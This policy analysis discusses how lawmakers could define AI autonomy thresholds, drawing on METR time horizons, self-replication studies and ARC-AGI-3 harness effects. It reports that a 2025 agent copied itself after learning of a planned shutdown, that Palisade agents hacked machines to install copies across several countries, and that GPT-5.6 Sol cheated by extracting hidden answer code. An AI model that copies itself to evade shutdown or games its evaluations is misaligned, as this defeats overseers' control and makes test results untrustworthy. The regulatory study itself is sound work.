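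Most jobs also lack an automatic test of success. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. Real tasks may involve other people, limited resources or conditions that change halfway through. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones, even when the tasks were the same length. But performance was improving at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

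Developers' internal data support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents succeeded on an estimated 46 percent of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those two ranges reaches 50 percent at a little over two hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent at monitoring training runs to 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

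Naam uses figures like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. He estimates that at 80 percent success, the horizon is about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The comparison is inexact because the models differ, as do the people whose time sets the length of a task. Still, the gap is at least 15-fold, and with the Google figure it exceeds the 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work at Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

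These results give someone deciding whether to replace a worker good reason to distrust the headline number, but they matter less for some of the dangers a law is concerned with. Breaking into a computer, for example, has a clear success criterion, so an agent can try an exploit, see that it failed and try again, much as it does in METR's tests. A horizon measured on clean software tasks may therefore predict hacking better than it predicts office work.

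The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a separate horizon for cyber tasks, which are more closely connected to a specific harm. A law on cyberattacks could use a horizon like this and exclude general programming. Other harms would need other tests, since skill at hacking is a poor guide to whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Is a longer task a more dangerous one?

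It is sensible to associate long tasks with danger because many of the worst things an AI system might do alone would take a person weeks or months, and a system that loses track of its work after ten minutes can't do them. Kwa and colleagues mention developing weapons and self-replicating outside human control. They write that they can't rule out catastrophic harm from a system with a one-month horizon, even at 50 percent reliability.

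The one-month threshold was chosen partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long, and partly because a system able to do a month's work could write large applications or found a start-up. These are reasons to expect economic value, but they aren't evidence that danger begins at one month. They would justify close attention to such a system, but a developer that challenged the threshold in court could fairly ask what they have to do with public safety.

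Many harmful acts are also short. An agent needs only seconds to delete a database or send money to the wrong account. METR's definition of a task leaves out harm done by repetition too. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. That makes sense for measuring difficulty, but a fraud against 1,000 pensioners is also a short task done 1,000 times, and an agent with a one-hour horizon could carry it out.

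The right success rate depends on the harm too. An employer may want an agent that succeeds at least 80 percent of the time, but a criminal may be happy with 20 percent if he can easily try again after a failure. On Opus 4.5's curve, the 20 percent horizon is about 52 hours, more than 100 times the 80 percent horizon. If an agent had a 23 percent chance of completing a 40-hour task, ten independent attempts would give it a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts are not independent, as shown by GPT-5 failing some tasks every time. Repeated failures might also alert the victim. METR's tasks provide little evidence about that, because almost none involve an opponent trying to stop the agent.

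A time horizon also does not measure what the system would choose to do. An agent that finds a security flaw in order to repair it can get the same score as one that finds it to steal data, so a duty that depends on a system's goals needs separate evidence of them.

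## Can self-replication and independent acquisition of resources be defined in law?

A legislature could name a particular ability that it fears instead of measuring how long a system can work. Autonomous replication is an obvious candidate, because a system that can copy itself to new machines and pay for them may be very hard to switch off. A court would need to know which steps the system must carry out, what help it may have, and whether it matters if anyone allowed it.

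### From METR's concept to RepliBench

METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar problems in the outside world. The agents METR tested completed only the easiest of 12 related tasks. Those agents are long obsolete, but grouping replication with resources still makes sense, because a copy that can't pay for its server depends on someone else to keep paying. METR did not require an agent to obtain its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and allowed a tester to supply them.

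RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, has 20 tasks in four areas: obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy of the model on it, and keeping access to it. Some tasks involve passing financial services' identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by the summer of 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on the new machine and keep their access to it. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing.

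### Why passing every part does not prove the whole

Suppose that replication takes five steps and that an agent completes each one in 80 percent of tests. If the steps are independent, it will complete all five in about 33 percent of attempts (0.8^5). To complete all five 80 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time.

The steps may well not be independent, in which case the same five scores are consistent with any success rate on the whole chain from zero to 80 percent. If one weakness causes all the failures, they will fall on the same attempts, and the agent could complete the chain up to 80 percent of the time. If every failure falls on a different attempt, every attempt will include a failure (5 × 20 percent), and the agent will never complete the chain.

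Testing each step separately can also hide how one step affects the next. An agent might rent a server that is too small to run its model. It could pass a test of renting servers and a test of installing the model on a suitable server, but fail to do both in a row. But retries help here, as they do with single tasks. Two independent tries at each step would raise the success rate from 80 to 96 percent per step and from 33 to 82 percent for the whole chain, unless a failed try locks an account.

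The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try. A law could still use scores on component tasks as a screen, requiring developers of high-scoring models to pay for a test of the whole replication process.

### The claim that models had already crossed the line

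Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran such a test in 2024. They reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B made a live, separate copy of itself in nine of ten trials, and one built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in five of ten. This was surprising because OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models were far from replicating. With only ten trials per agent, the success rates are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to almost 100 percent for the Qwen agent and from about 19 to 81 percent for the Llama agent.

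The argument was mostly over what the researchers had supplied. They told the agent to replicate itself and gave it a machine, command-line access and a folder containing its own weights and code. The agent had to work out how its parts fitted together and start a second copy of itself, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. Critics replied that this amounted to copying files and starting programs, which language models already did well. They added that METR's concept also required an agent to make money and buy computing power with it.

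A follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), partly addressed this. It found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate, including one whose model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. This time the agent had to get past a login on a separate target device and install missing software. The researchers also complained that OpenAI and Google had published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to reproduce the companies' results.

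Both sides could accept the measurements, which showed that a mid-sized model from 2024 could start a working copy of itself once someone had supplied the files, the instruction and access to a machine. Whether that crossed a "red line" depended on how the term was defined, and no statute defined it.

### What later tests added

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the security lab Palisade Research, set a harder task, in which the agent had to break into another computer before it could install a copy of itself there. The best success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. However, the target computers had weak defences, and Palisade told the agents which ones to attack.

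The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of the study, *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, attributes the 81 percent success rate to Claude Opus 4.6 installing a Qwen model. Claude has no access to its own weights, so Palisade used Qwen as a stand-in. The two Qwen models that copied themselves succeeded in 19 and 33 percent of attempts. If a statute required a system to copy *itself*, only those lower figures would count.

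In October 2026, Anthropic reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed to spread between household devices but struggled with the full sequence (Gupta, 2026, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*). Stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests, after Anthropic had removed some security steps. Anthropic expected small models to complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

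A statute could break replication into five elements. The table compares how three sets of tests handled them.

| Element | Fudan test, 2024 | RepliBench | Palisade test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing resources | Researchers supplied a machine | Separate tasks | Agent broke into assigned machines |
| Obtaining its own weights | Researchers supplied them | Separate tasks | Qwen had its own; Claude and GPT installed Qwen's |
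| Running a working copy | Agent did this | Separate tasks | Agent did this |
| Paying for it | Unnecessary | Separate tasks on obtaining money | Unnecessary |
| Persisting | Copy had to stay alive on its own | Separate tasks | In one run, the last copy still worked when the team stopped |

A law that required all five would not cover the Palisade agents, because an agent that takes over someone else's computer doesn't need to pay for one. The law should therefore treat payment as one of several ways to obtain computing power, alongside theft and persuading somebody to provide it.

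Persistence is harder to define, since a copy that runs for an hour in a laboratory hasn't had to survive anyone's attempt to remove it. A statute would have to state how long a copy must survive and how the tester should try to remove it. Copies are also harder to remove when they are spread across several countries. In one Palisade run, a Qwen agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, so an order from any one country's regulator would have reached only some of them.

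### Earning money

There is less evidence that an agent could support itself. RepliBench's tasks for obtaining money are simplified versions of real ones. In a more realistic trial, Anthropic let Claude run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and it described a second phase that December. But even a large profit there would be weak evidence that a copy outside its developer's control could support itself, because Anthropic provided the premises and kept the model running, and no one was trying to close the account.

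The amount an agent must earn to keep running depends on the size of its model. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for a suitable chip, a model that fits on one chip, as the smaller of Palisade's two Qwen models does, would cost about $1,460 a month to run continuously. The Fudan researchers used eight chips to run two copies at full precision, so one copy would need four chips and cost about $5,840 a month. A legal test should subtract these costs from the agent's income, because otherwise it would count a business that takes in $3,000 a month and spends $4,000.

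"Acquiring resources" can also mean spending money that a person has handed over. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public connections between AI systems and financial tools, and found that a growing share of those published between December 2024 and July 2025 let the AI system carry out transactions itself. The trend reflects the autonomy people give AI systems rather than what the systems are capable of. A law about independent acquisition would have to separate what an agent earns or steals from what its owner lets it spend.

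### Four hard cases

Published definitions of self-replication differ in what they require. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as models copying themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", so an agent that copies itself because a tester told it to does not meet the definition. The institute's shorter summary leaves out this condition and refers only to models making copies that can replicate across the internet. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, working replica on other machines "without human supervision", and treats unauthorized spread as a more worrying form.

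An ordinary computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without human help or the owners' permission, so a definition based on lack of authorization would cover it. A definition based on lack of instruction probably would not, because the worm's author programmed it to copy itself. Computer misuse laws can already deal with worms, so an AI statute could exclude them by requiring the copy to contain a trained model that plans its own next step. This planning also creates the extra danger, because Anthropic's concern, as Gupta reports it, is that an AI system could work out how to enter devices it had never seen before.

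An agent that copies a model between servers on an administrator's instructions may be doing routine maintenance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests agents on this kind of job by asking them to balance the load on a service, where starting another copy is a sensible way to handle more requests. If the job runs overnight with nobody watching, it happens "without human supervision", even though the company ordered it. An agent that copies some other model hasn't copied itself, but a compressed copy of its own model is harder to classify. The law should probably cover modified copies that keep most of the original's abilities, since otherwise shrinking the file slightly would be enough to avoid it.

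An agent might also rent a server with its user's card. If the user asked for a working website, the agent has acquired a resource without a specific instruction, but few people would call that an emergency. The purchase is authorized if the user provided the card for the website, but not if the card was for groceries. The card works either way, so, as with the shop agent's refund, the agent's credentials allow more than its instructions do. The purchase becomes relevant to replication only if the agent then installs itself on the server.

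The last case is a system that can replicate only when someone supplies credentials, such as the login to a company's cloud account. Such a system can still count as self-replicating. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) calls it a misunderstanding to think that a self-replicating thing must build itself from scratch, and notes that organisms also need energy and an environment. But the risk from such a system differs between companies, so the statute should list what the tester supplies at the start. It could also require the agent to leave its copy with roughly the same resources, including money and access. An agent that used up a $1,000 starting balance to make one copy with no money would then fail the test, because the copy could not make another.

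### Ability, instruction or authorization?

The ability to self-replicate, like other autonomous capabilities, is a suitable trigger for duties before release, even if a model has never tried to copy itself and cannot currently reach its own weights. A ban based on that ability would be far too broad unless the test were demanding. Under the standard Pan and colleagues used in 2025, a ban would have covered about a third of the systems they tested, including models that people had already downloaded and nobody could recall.

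Defining self-replication as unauthorized copying suits incident reporting and prohibitions on conduct. The law would have to say whose permission counts, because a thief could authorize a stolen model to copy itself onto his own servers. It should require permission from both the owner of the receiving machine and someone with the right to copy the model. A hobbyist who owns two computers could give both permissions for an openly licensed model.

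Lack of instruction is the weakest of the three as a legal condition. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes two dangers: people who deliberately release self-replicating agents, and agents that replicate on their own initiative. A rule limited to uninstructed copying would not cover deliberate release.

A definition that depended on whether the agent was instructed to replicate would lead to disputes over what counts as an instruction. In one of the 2024 Fudan scenarios, planted code contained an instruction to replicate on receiving a shutdown signal. In a 2025 scenario, the agent was working on an unrelated task when it learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself. An order to "keep this service running at all costs" would fall somewhere between these cases. Investigators should still record what the agent had been told, because an unprompted copy points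 to a problem with the model, whereas a person may be responsible for a prompted one. As of its December 2025 report, the AI Security Institute had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate.

### Red lines without a legal definition

International appeals have generally been stricter. The Asilomar AI Principles, which many researchers and business leaders endorsed in 2017, warned about systems that replicate and improve themselves. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

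Read literally, that rule covers what a system is able to do, and it requires people to help as well as approve. An agent that starts extra copies of itself to balance the load on a company's servers would break it if the administrator approved the job but didn't help with it. The wording works as a statement of principle, but a regulator who enforced it would have to forbid some ordinary data-centre work or assume exceptions that the text doesn't contain.

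The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its supporting material gives self-replication as an example of what the agreement might prohibit, but leaves the definition to governments.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the EU announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies made a similar commitment, and some company frameworks have listed replication as an ability to track. But no government appears to have adopted a definition of autonomous replication that a court could apply. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves but does not define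 what counts as a copy. The AI Security Institute's definitions describe its own research and are not legally binding.

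## Should the measurement attach to the model, the system or the deployment?

Every autonomy score depends on the combination of model, scaffold, tools and computing budget, so researchers can disagree about what it shows. Their disagreement about whether an agent had replicated itself, for example, was mostly about what the testers had supplied.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Its scores depend on how few moves an AI system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026: 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

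The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The higher score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it gets long. The two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons, but that doesn't explain the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent in the other. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 percent. A legal threshold of 80 percent would therefore cover Astra at every effort setting in the second harness and at none in the standard one.

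OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company turned on the same two features. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time.

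ARC Prize keeps its standard harness because identical conditions allow a fair comparison between companies, and it now reports both results. Readers can still mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. A regulator comparing two developers' test reports could easily make the same mistake.

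ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure task length, so these results can't show how far a better harness would extend a time horizon. But they show why a statute can't simply refer to "the model's score". Ideally, a safety law would use the highest score anyone could get from the model with the available scaffolds, tools and computation. No test can find that maximum, because somebody may later build a better harness.

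### Three places to attach a duty

A model trigger would base the developer's duties on the model's best score in a specified set of harnesses. This is simple, since there is one model and one responsible company, but it misses what other people build with the model later. A system trigger would depend on tests of each combination of model, scaffold and tools, and whoever assembled the combination would bear the duty. This is more accurate, but the result may be out of date after the next update. A deployment trigger would depend on how one operator uses the system and what the operator allows it to do. This closely reflects the system's permissions but places no duty on the developer.

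The table applies each trigger to four difficult cases.

| Case | Model trigger | System trigger | Deployment trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up's scaffold doubles the score | Misses it unless the developer's test allowed for better scaffolds | Covers the start-up | Covers customers that give the agent enough freedom |
| Someone fine-tunes open weights after release | Covers the new version if someone tests it | Covers whoever builds a system with it | Covers the operators a regulator can find |
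| Many agents cooperate, each below the line | Misses them | Covers them if the law counts them as one system | Covers them if one operator runs them all |
| A developer uses its model only internally | Covers it from the first test | Covers it if the law includes systems for the builder's own use | Covers it if internal use counts as deployment |

Suppose a model has a time horizon of five hours in its developer's harness, and a start-up's scaffold raises it to ten, past a legal threshold of eight. If the legal duty attaches to the system, it falls on the start-up, which can't retrain the model and may struggle to pay for the test. The developer may not know about the increase. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, finds that the EU's AI Act doesn't directly require a company that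 modifies a system to tell the original provider.

A regulator could instead attach the measurement to the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks through scaffolding, and the Act's Annex XIII includes tools among its criteria for designating such models. A drafter could also build in a margin, so that a model with a four-hour horizon in the developer's harness triggers the duties meant for an eight-hour horizon. But nobody knows how large the margin should be. This example allows for a doubling of the horizon, while two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

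Open weights are harder to deal with because the developer can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, may give it abilities that the released version lacked. In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model that took 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, which would cost roughly $2.3 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. Someone who cheaply fine-tunes a model to work alone for longer could stay well below the one-third threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that this threshold is only indicative, so a smaller modification might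 also count.

An autonomy trigger would require a test of the fine-tuned version, but a regulator can't expect every hobbyist to run one. A more practical rule would have the developer fine-tune the model for long, unaided work before releasing the weights, and would base the duties on that version's score. This wouldn't anticipate every later improvement, but the test would happen while the developer could still decide against release.

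Agents working together can cross a threshold that none of them reaches alone. Suppose they divide an eight-hour job into 16 half-hour pieces and complete each piece 95 percent of the time. If failures are independent, they finish the whole job in 44 percent of attempts (0.95^16). If another agent spots every failure and orders one retry, the success rate rises to 99.75 percent for each piece and 96 percent for the whole job. Real failures will often be related and some will go unnoticed, but testing one agent at a time would not detect the improvement.

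The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about someone, so that a provider can't escape the rules by dividing its product into harmless-looking parts. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants.

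A law on autonomy could borrow the idea, but the draft guidelines group agents by purpose, so the law would need a different test. The test could be whether one company configured the agents to share work. Even then, agents from different companies that meet on an online marketplace might not belong to anyone's system. The guidelines won't be binding even after they are adopted because, as the European Commission notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

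A developer may give a model access to its code and computers long before any customer sees the model. Many of the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service, and the Act exempts earlier research and testing unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A recital also suggests that the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes. CERRE explains that this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or uses that affect people's rights. CERRE thinks these conditions leave a lot of room for argument. For instance, a back-office model may gradually become essential to a service that customers use. If a duty began with the developer's own test result, nobody would have to decide when internal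 use becomes deployment.

No single unit works for all four cases, but a law can use more than one. It could keep the developer's duties before release and the operator's duties over permissions, and also require a company that builds a more capable system to notify the regulator and the developer.

### A scale for permissions

To set duties for operators, lawmakers need some way to describe how much freedom an agent has. Feng and colleagues propose five levels that depend on the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they imagine the same model, with the same tools and computer, handling a user's request at every level to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

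| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports when asked | Directs the whole job |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan or takes over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or permission | Approves or refuses |
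| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Reads the activity log or switches the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's choice, while others tie it more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI grows more capable. Both views fit a scheme like that of Zheng and colleagues, in which capability limits the levels of autonomy a company may choose.

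Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the five levels back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts the five levels for agents that companies build for their own use and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, even if that is another AI agent. An agent that must ask for approval could therefore be at level 4 even if software grants every request with no person involved. A law meant to keep people in control would have to specify a human user.

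### What an autonomy certificate would certify

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

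A level 3 certificate would therefore show that the agent consults its user, but not that it is safe or incapable of doing the work alone. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that fails a test of that ability because it must wait for approval. They argue that the risks are similar if a user can approve with one click. A law that exempted the level 4 agent from a capability test would rely heavily on the user's approval as a safeguard, and the user might stop reading the requests and approve everything.

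The proposed way of finding an agent's level is also weak because it doesn't show why the agent needs help. Testers would first run the agent without help, then increase user involvement until it succeeded often enough, and the amount of help it needed would determine its level. An agent might need help because its designer made it ask permission, or because it isn't very good at the task. The invoice-paying script would probably need constant help on a general benchmark and get a low level, although in practice it runs unsupervised. Testers should separately check whether the agent stops when its permissions require it to.

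Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't remove a system from the high-risk category merely by adding a human to the process. Human involvement can only help show that the system's task is minor, such as preparing documents for someone else's decision. An autonomy trigger could treat supervision similarly, so that it reduces an operator's duties without changing the developer's test result.

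### Which changes reopen the question

A certificate would lapse if the agent's specifications or environment changed. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, which gives the agent new occasions to ask for the user's approval. Minor updates could go through a faster review, but Feng and colleagues don't say exactly what counts as minor.

Some changes to a model clearly shouldn't require a new test. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists storing the model in another format and running it on different chips, as long as its outputs stay the same. Fine-tuning a model, removing information from it and reducing the precision of its weights do change how it behaves. The study puts scaffolds, tools and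 better prompts in a separate category because they can improve performance without modifying the model.

To decide whether a modified model is new, Pacchiardi and colleagues would test it before and after the change in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's levels and b₁ to b₄ are the modified model's. If d exceeds a threshold, the law could treat the modified model as new. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

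This would be a poor rule for reopening an autonomy test. A model that loses one level of ability gets the same d as one that gains a level, though only the gain is likely to take it over the threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure wouldn't treat a model as new if it had improved at only a few specific tasks, but a regulator would want to retest a model that had improved only at working unattended or breaking into computers. And because d compares models rather than whole systems, it could show no difference when a new scaffold doubled a system's time horizon. An autonomy law would do better to require repeating a small part of the autonomy test after a change, and the full test if the score had risen noticeably.

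For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a phrase also used in the proposed US FRONTIER Act. The EU definition excludes changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment. CERRE suggests that the Commission list the kinds of change that may matter, including added tools, agent scaffolds, weaker safeguards and new arrangements for human oversight. An autonomy law could specify which company must respond to each kind of change on such a list. Removing an approval step, for example, should trigger the operator's duties again, but it gives the developer no reason to repeat a capability test.

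Planning for changes in advance is attractive when developers update their products every few weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this can work for fine-tuning, because they know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. A developer could still promise to retest if the score rose by more than a stated amount, but it would then have to measure the score after each update.

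Small updates can also add up. If each one lengthens a system's time horizon by 8 percent, ten of them will more than double it (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16), taking a four-hour system past eight hours. CERRE suggests periodic reassessment to catch this drift, though it warns of the extra work. Each update should be compared with the last fully tested version, because comparing it only with the previous update would miss the total change.

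A system's behaviour can change even when its developer does nothing. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor releases a routine update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on, so it may perform worse. Neither vendor would find the fault by retesting its product alone, so the duty to test the two together would have to fall on the hospital or whoever connected them.

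## Are autonomy measurements reliable enough to decide who is covered by a law?

Even when a law specifies which combination of model and software to test, the result must be accurate enough to show which systems the law covers. The 95 percent confidence intervals METR publishes with its time horizons are wide. In January 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, or roughly three to twelve hours. That month, one of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that they had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If a law applied only to systems with horizons above four hours, that uncertainty would leave it unclear whether the model was covered.

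### Where the error comes from

METR's software calculates an interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and attempts from the data and recalculating the horizon each time. The interval therefore mostly shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

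The problem is worst at the top of the range, because long tasks are scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder points out. Kinniment and colleagues updated the tests in November 2026, so the figures here describe the earlier suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Almost all the difference came from a few AI research engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

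The human times are uncertain too, especially for the longest tasks, where METR had to estimate most of them. It found that 80 percent of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. When times are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates, which would make the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower their horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. But METR also ignores people who attempted a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

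Results also vary when METR repeats a test. It ran five models on the original tasks with its old and new testing software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this variation was chance, and some probably came from differences in the scaffold. A law with a 150-minute threshold would have covered Sonnet 4.5 when tested with the new software but not with the old.

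The measured horizon also depends on the choice of statistical model. METR's March 2026 correction removed a term that had made its curves slightly too shallow. If that lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 percent, it would fall from 320 to 256 minutes, which still exceeds a four-hour threshold but no longer a five-hour one. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. Fithian recommends reading any horizon alongside plots of how well the statistical model fits the data, which is good advice for researchers but hard to write into a legal threshold.

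The largest discrepancy comes from what counts as success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these results a robust measurement.

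A 16-hour threshold would exempt Sol under METR's usual scoring and cover it under either alternative. The statute would therefore have to state how to score cheating. At a four-hour threshold, the scoring method would make no difference, because every interval begins at five hours or more.

### Three ways to apply the same threshold

A regulator could compare the threshold with METR's point estimate, its single best figure. It could instead use the lower bound of the interval, which would cover only systems almost certainly above the threshold, or the upper bound, which would exempt only systems almost certainly below it. The table applies all three rules to thresholds of 4 and 16 hours.

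| Model | Point estimate | 95 percent interval | Rules that cover it at 4 hours | Rules that cover it at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | None | None |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | Upper bound | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | Point estimate, upper bound | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | All three | Upper bound |
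| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | All three | Upper bound |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | All three | Point estimate, upper bound |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 release and predate the March correction. Cotra gives the interval for Opus 4.6.

With a four-hour threshold, a rule based on point estimates covers Opus 4.5 and exempts GPT-5, although their intervals overlap from 170 to 480 minutes. With a 16-hour threshold, a rule based on lower bounds covers none of these models, not even Mythos Preview. Almost no model may be able to meet that threshold on a suite with five tasks of that length.

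Each rule implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that a system is above the threshold, H the harm from wrongly exempting it, and C the cost of wrongly covering it. Covering the system is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

The point-estimate rule covers a system when p is above about 50 percent, which makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. The lower-bound rule requires about 97.5 percent, which makes sense if wrongly covering a system is 39 times as bad as wrongly exempting one (97.5 ÷ 2.5). The upper-bound rule reverses that ratio. A law that requires "95 percent confidence" may impose one of these ratios, though few legislators would choose either deliberately.

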